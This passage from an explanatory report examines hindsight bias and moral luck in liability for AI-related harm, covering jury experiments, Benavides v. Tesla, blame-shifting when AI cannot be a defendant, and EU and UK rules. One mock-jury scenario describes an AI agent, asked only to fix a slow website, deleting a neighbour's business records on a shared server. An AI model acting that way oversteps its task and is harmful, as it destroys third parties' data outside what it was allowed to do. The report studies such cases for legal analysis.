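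None of this would apply directly to the pharmacy, since the American rules cover companies that develop the most advanced models, not hospitals that use agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that extends beyond those companies. They note that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already available by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements its law to influence rules elsewhere, so the state's choice of trigger would matter beyond its borders.

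### Whether no-blame review lets people off

A near miss leaves no injured person to complain, so usually only the people involved know it happened. They have little reason to report it if they expect punishment. This is the argument for no-blame review, in which investigators look for causes and promise not to penalise people for honest mistakes they report. The US aviation regulator, for example, generally waives fines and licence suspensions for a pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days.

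Critics object that such promises weaken accountability. An operator who approves dangerous requests without reading them could escape punishment by filling in a form. The problem is more serious with AI systems, because punishing the AI achieves little. If the hospital excuses the operator and the regulator excuses the company, nobody is accountable for the overdose. Elish's cases also raise the worry that an inquiry that avoids blaming anyone can avoid naming the managers who ignored earlier faults.

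The objection is stronger for companies. A pilot who reports an error gives something up and gains protection from a penalty, but a company might disclose an incident early mainly to limit what a regulator can do about it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes an American government task force's warning to AI companies that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

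A well-designed system doesn't excuse everything. In what safety specialists call a "just culture", people are not punished for honest errors but can be punished for recklessness, deliberate violations or concealment. The pharmacy operator who read the 5% figure and misjudged the urgency would get training. One who approved 40 requests in a row without opening them would face discipline, whether or not any of the 40 caused harm. The hospital can also have one team learn from the event and another decide on penalties under its own rules of evidence. Who should pay the injured patient is a separate legal question.

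On this view, punishing people only when harm occurs is the weaker form of accountability. In the example of 1,000 approvals, it reaches 20 people and lets the other 980 think they did well. Reviewers who also learn about near misses can find the careless operators among the 980, and can deal with a manager whose staffing keeps everyone in a hurry.

The reply works better for individuals than for companies. A company can search its own logs and calculate whether disclosure is in its interest, so protection for reporting makes sense only if there is also a real penalty for hiding an incident. It is also unclear whether AI companies would respond to legal protection as pilots have, since pilots rarely have investors or competitors to consider when deciding whether to report.

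Even in aviation, a pilot's protection still depends partly on luck, because the waiver for pilots who report their mistakes does not apply if the mistake led to an accident. If two pilots make and report the same mistake but only one crashes as a result, that pilot alone loses the protection. Regulators may have good reasons for this, including what they owe to the victims. A hospital that copies the system for its AI operators should decide whether to copy this exclusion too.

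## What do these findings mean for courts and liability rules?

A hospital can choose to review its near misses, but a civil court almost never sees one, because people sue over losses. Every judge and juror in a claim about the pharmacy overdose would know from the start that a patient was hurt. How much that knowledge can distort the result depends on what they have to decide.

### How hindsight turns reasonable care into negligence

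In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant took less than reasonable care. American lawyers often define reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of injury without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the hospital could pay staff $10,000 to check the dosing records after an update. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of an injury that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000, less than the cost of the check, so the hospital may skip it. If a patient is then injured and jurors estimate that the chance was 5%, they would put the expected loss at $25,000, and skipping the check looks negligent.

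A smaller error can also change the verdict. The cost of the precaution equals the expected loss when the risk is 2%, so jurors only need to overestimate the risk by just over one percentage point. If the real risk had been 1 in 10,000, they would have to overestimate it by a factor of 200. Hindsight therefore distorts verdicts most in close cases. It can also distort L, the size of the loss, since a dosing error might cause anything from a day of nausea to a death, and jurors may use the injury that happened instead of the average one.

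In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the formula on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and listened to a 30-minute recording. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to hire an operator for the winter, when no ships pass, in case ice or debris collects under the bridge and causes a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the formula the city should hire one if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

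One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, and the others heard the same witnesses as jurors, after a runaway barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The evidence was close to the threshold. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years but couldn't describe any of them.

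Only 24% of the committee members (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge had told all the jurors to use only the information available when the city decided. About half also heard a warning about hindsight and an instruction to think of other ways events could have turned out. These additions made almost no difference, as 56% of the jurors who heard them held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

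Alternative endings worked better for Kneer and Skoczeń, whose participants read a story that described both endings. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors only had to imagine the other ending, and may not have done so. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier successful studies, people had to give reasons why things might have gone differently. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) calls the effectiveness of a pre-jury instruction promising, so the wording and timing may matter.

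Part of the 33-point gap may come from the setting, since a committee plans and a trial assigns blame. The jurors were students who decided alone, without being told that the plaintiff has to prove the case. Some participants may also have decided first and then picked a probability on the side of 10% that supported their decision. Jurors who sided with the bakery put the yearly risk at 18% on average, and committee members who wanted an operator put it at 16%, while those who decided the other way gave about 7% in both settings. If participants did decide first, making jurors write down a probability won't ensure that they base the verdict on it.

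Legal training may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges showed this bias in a criminal negligence case, although it describes earlier evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent.

A court could also go wrong by ignoring the outcome. *Hindsight Evidence*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how risky a decision was when it was made and how good the decision was, and criticises courts for handling such evidence haphazardly. An injury is a fair reason to raise an uncertain estimate of the risk, but a court has less reason to rely on the injury if the parties have measured the risk by rerunning the AI system.

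### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. For manufactured goods, it mainly takes the form of product liability, under which the maker pays if a defect caused the harm. Jurors don't need to estimate what a careful company would have done, because the company makes that calculation itself. A software vendor that has to pay for every injury will skip the check that costs $10,000 because it expects to pay only $5,000 in damages, which is the right choice under the Hand formula.

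Luck also matters less to a large company than to one person. If the vendor's agent installs 10,000 updates a year and each has a 1% chance of causing an injury, about 100 will cause one, and between 80 and 120 will in most years. At $500,000 per injury, the vendor can expect to pay about $50 million a year. But whether an operator who approves one update contributes to an injury is a matter of luck. Liability based on outcomes is therefore easier to defend for companies than for the people who work with their products.

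Jurors still have to decide whether the product was defective, and knowledge of the accident can affect that decision. Florida courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The second test, like the Hand formula, requires jurors to consider the probability of harm. A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, but a similar instruction to Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors didn't protect the city.

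After finding a defect, jurors may have to divide the fault between the maker and other people. They may also award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The outcome probably has the most influence on the decision about punitive damages, because people want more punishment after harm even when they agree on the risk.

### Benavides v. Tesla

All three decisions came up in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

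In August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

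The driver's larger share of responsibility fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more when a driver and a car both make mistakes. But McGee was not a moral crumple zone, because the jury also held the company responsible for its design.

Chance decided who was hurt, and this greatly affected the damages. According to Marquette Law School, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If the same driving and the same Tesla design had led McGee to hit a tree and die, and a jury had divided the fault in the same way, his family would have recovered nothing in most American states, because he bore most of the fault.

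Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and business groups supported it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that hindsight makes jurors see the lack of features that were rare at the time, such as cameras that monitor the driver, as an obvious omission.

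The brief is partisan, but the mechanism it describes is plausible because the jury was judging a 2019 design in 2025. However, the plaintiffs also emphasised Tesla's history of crashes, and those that happened before McGee's are legitimate evidence of what Tesla should have known about the risk. The verdict alone can't show how much the death influenced the jurors, because no jury considered a case in which the Model S ran the same stop sign and hit nobody.

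The appeal also concerns the limit on punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. The trial judge applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million. The business groups apply it only to Tesla's share, which would limit the punitive award to $127.7 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as still pending in August 2026.

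### Where the blame goes when an AI cannot be at fault

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so jurors who blame it have to place that blame elsewhere. In the preregistered study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors and tracked where they placed the blame.

Each participant judged two of four cases, each with a loss of $100,000:

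- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer uses one to extract a ransom from the influencer's husband.
- A man with kidney disease ignores the warning on an AI diet plan and follows a friend's advice to fast as well.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- An AI agent that a restaurant owner has asked to fix a slow website deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

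Participants learned that a party is at fault only if it failed to take care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and this kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the AI system and the company that built and ran it. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

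In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. These participants did so in 40% of their judgments about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, but in only 16% and 10% of those about the ransom and the diet, where the company had not contributed to the harm. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and the true values could both be zero.

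Three participants gave identical answers about the novel in the first round but reacted differently when they had to leave out the AI. The last two columns show what their answers would mean if each defendant paid only for its own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Company owes | Victim can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| One participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 | $90,000 |
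| Another participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| The remaining participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the second row gave the AI's fault to the company. The next one spread it among everybody in proportion to their existing shares, and the last put more blame on the victim and the user and less on the company. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or user.

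The researchers measured leakage by two standards. Under the first, the company should absorb all the AI's fault, and leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI (73%). Under the second, a proportional increase for everybody is acceptable, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95 (27%). The second figure is better evidence that jurors blame victims and users unfairly, because American courts also usually spread a missing share in proportion when a defendant can't pay. Those 26 judgments are about 7% of all the judgments in the analysis.

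Some participants may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered them. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI still included, although participants saw their earlier answers, which makes accidental changes less likely. Participants also decided alone and heard no arguments from lawyers. Harm occurred in every case, so the study can't show whether a lucky or unlucky result changes how much blame the AI receives or who that blame shifts to.

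### How thresholds change the award

American states convert the jury's percentages of fault into money in different ways. Many use thresholds, so a difference of one percentage point can decide whether a victim receives anything. The table applies several rules to one finding, in which the victim is 10% at fault, the company 20% and the user 70%. The loss is $100,000 and the user has no money.

| Rule | How it works | Victim receives |
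|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence with proportionate liability | The victim's share is deducted and each defendant pays its own share | $20,000 |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 |
| 50% bar | A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Any defendant at fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed | $90,000 |
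| Joint and several liability from 51% | Only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay everything | $20,000 |

In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught participants the rules and let them divide the fault again, with a calculator showing what each party would pay. A third of participants learned only the rules in the first row, while the others learned one rule with a threshold. The researchers expected some jurors to change their findings to help the victim.

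Participants rarely crossed the relevant threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) when they knew about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) when they didn't. None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The individual changes are more striking than the average. One participant lowered the victim's fault for the deleted records from 50% to 49%, which under the 50% bar raised the victim's compensation from nothing to $51,000. Another raised the company's fault for the leaked novel from 10% to exactly 51%, which increased the most it might have to pay from $10,000 to $95,000. To justify this, the participant assumed that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript was safe, which was not in the story. None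 of the participants who explained such a change mentioned the money.

In close cases, jurors may adjust blame to affect compensation more often than the experiment suggests, because many judgments in it were too far from a compensation threshold for a small change to matter. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), a study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame where doing so would bar compensation. That study compared states, so other differences between them might explain the result.

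### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Several experiments have asked mock jurors to judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each member of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the physician's decision harmed the patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable if they reject AI advice.

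A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* tested a similar conflict in radiology. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, the 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the main result, that participants judged the radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality that the AI had found.

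| What participants read about the AI | Held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the bleed, but half its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | |

Jurors can reasonably consider the AI's answer when judging a radiologist who missed a bleed. If the software missed it too, the bleed was probably hard to see. If the software found it, the radiologist overruled a warning. But participants also knew that the warning was correct, which the radiologist did not. A system whose findings are wrong half the time gives a radiologist good reason for doubt. Participants became much more lenient when they learned the error rate, which helped them judge the warning as it would have looked beforehand.

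The radiologist's way of working also affected mock jurors' judgments. In a follow-up study that Penn State announced, nearly 75% of jurors thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice and made the same mistake.

None of these experiments varied the outcome. The patient was always harmed, or the abnormality was always there. To measure the effect of luck, researchers would need to add a matching version in which the doctor rejects the same advice but the patient recovers, and ask whether the doctor took reasonable care. For now, the experiments show only how jurors treat AI advice after things have gone wrong. Doctors who learn of the results may still respond by accepting advice they think is mistaken, since jurors would judge them less harshly if it fails.

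The same incentive applies to the pharmacy operator. If the agent had warned against an update and the operator had installed it anyway, the logged warning would look decisive after an overdose. To judge the warning fairly, a court would also need to know how often the agent had warned against updates that turned out to be safe.

### New rules in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker without proving carelessness. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law it replaces will still cover older products. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

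Several provisions limit hindsight. A product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Other provisions help the claimant by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

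The directive also makes the division of fault matter less. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the third party. Under such a rule, the Benavides jury's findings would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million in compensation instead of $42.57 million, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages. The maker can still owe less if the victim was partly at fault, so jurors or judges who shift blame from an AI to the victim would reduce the compensation.

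In the pharmacy case, the directive would cover the patient's claim against the vendor for a defective agent, but not a negligence claim against the hospital or the operator. The negligence claim would still depend on national law and on someone's view of whether a 5% risk was too high. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so the neighbour in Nguyen and colleagues' story could not use it to claim for the deleted business records.

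Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, and a company becomes answerable for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. If the vehicle asks this person to take over, they have a set period to do so before they become responsible again. The Act is more lenient than the participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment, who blamed an attentive driver who failed to take over immediately.

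A 2018 law requires a vehicle's insurer to compensate people the vehicle injures while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, but the victim doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end. The 2024 Act also sets up independent inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety and don't assign blame.

Luck still affects penalties under the Act. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information, and the offence is more serious if the problem leads to a death or serious injury. Two companies that hide the same fault could face different penalties because only one had a serious accident. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

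### Options for courts and legislators

American law already keeps the AI off the verdict form, for good reason. Jurors' percentages of blame have to add up to 100, as in two of Joo's studies, so a company would benefit if jurors could blame its product separately. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, divides responsibility between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to their relative fault.

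Removing the AI does not stop jurors from moving its blame to the victim, though. One alternative would be to let jurors assign a share of fault to the AI and have the judge add it to the share of the company that built it. Pennsylvania's courts treat employees in a similar way. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But adding the AI's share to the company's would be unfair if, for example, a hospital had switched off the AI's safety checks.

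Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect full compensation from the company if the user had no money. The rule wouldn't help when the blame had moved to the victim alone, which happened in 24% of the judgments that blamed the AI. It could also leave a small company that was 1% at fault paying for nearly the entire loss. The researchers accept this drawback because they expect the rule to make companies spend more on prevention.

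**Safe harbours for recorded risks.** A legislator could protect a defendant who recorded an estimate of the risk before acting and took every precaution it justified. The court would use the recorded figure in the Hand formula unless the claimant showed it was unreasonable. This goes further than letting an expert state the probability, because jurors could not replace the figure with their own. In the example of the $10,000 check, a recorded risk of 1% would protect the hospital even if a patient was injured.

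The rule would also make some claims easier to win. The pharmacy agent's request listed a 5% chance of damage. If such damage led to a $500,000 injury, the expected loss would be $25,000, and a hospital that skipped the $10,000 check would be negligent based on its own records.

The safe harbour's weakness is that companies would write the estimates that protect them. It would need outside audits that compared the recorded risks with how often harm occurred, and companies whose estimates were regularly too low would have to lose the protection. It would also leave some injured people without compensation, unless it blocked only punitive damages. Florida already has something similar, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief, because its courts typically don't allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that complied with industry standards. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), a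 Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, partly for this reason, but the Benavides jury awarded them.

A court can split a trial into separate hearings on whether the defendant was at fault and how much the defendant should pay. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that juries find fault less often when trials are split. Ideally, the jurors who judge the decision would not know about the accident, but Kamin and Rachlinski think this would be very hard in practice, since the trial itself suggests that something went wrong.

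Courts could more easily hide how bad the harm was than hide that it happened. Jurors could learn that an update had damaged dosing records and decide whether approving it was careless, without hearing whether the patient felt sick for a day or died. A second hearing would set the compensation. Severity would then influence the finding of fault less, but jurors would still know that harm had occurred. Holding two hearings also costs more, and most claims settle before trial, so many disputes would not benefit.

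Compulsory insurance can pay victims without anyone deciding who was careless. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost across their customers. Britain's rule for self-driving vehicles works on a similar principle.

The usual objection to insurance is that insured companies have less reason to be careful. Insurers can respond by charging more for riskier behaviour, but if they set premiums by past claims, a careless hospital that has been lucky will pay too little. AI systems give insurers better information. An insurer that could read the pharmacy's logs could base the premium on how often operators approve requests above a certain risk, including approvals that did no harm. A careless hospital would then pay a higher premium every year, whether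 or not a patient was hurt. However, it would have to share records that a claimant's lawyer might later demand, and some hospitals would probably rather pay more than share them.
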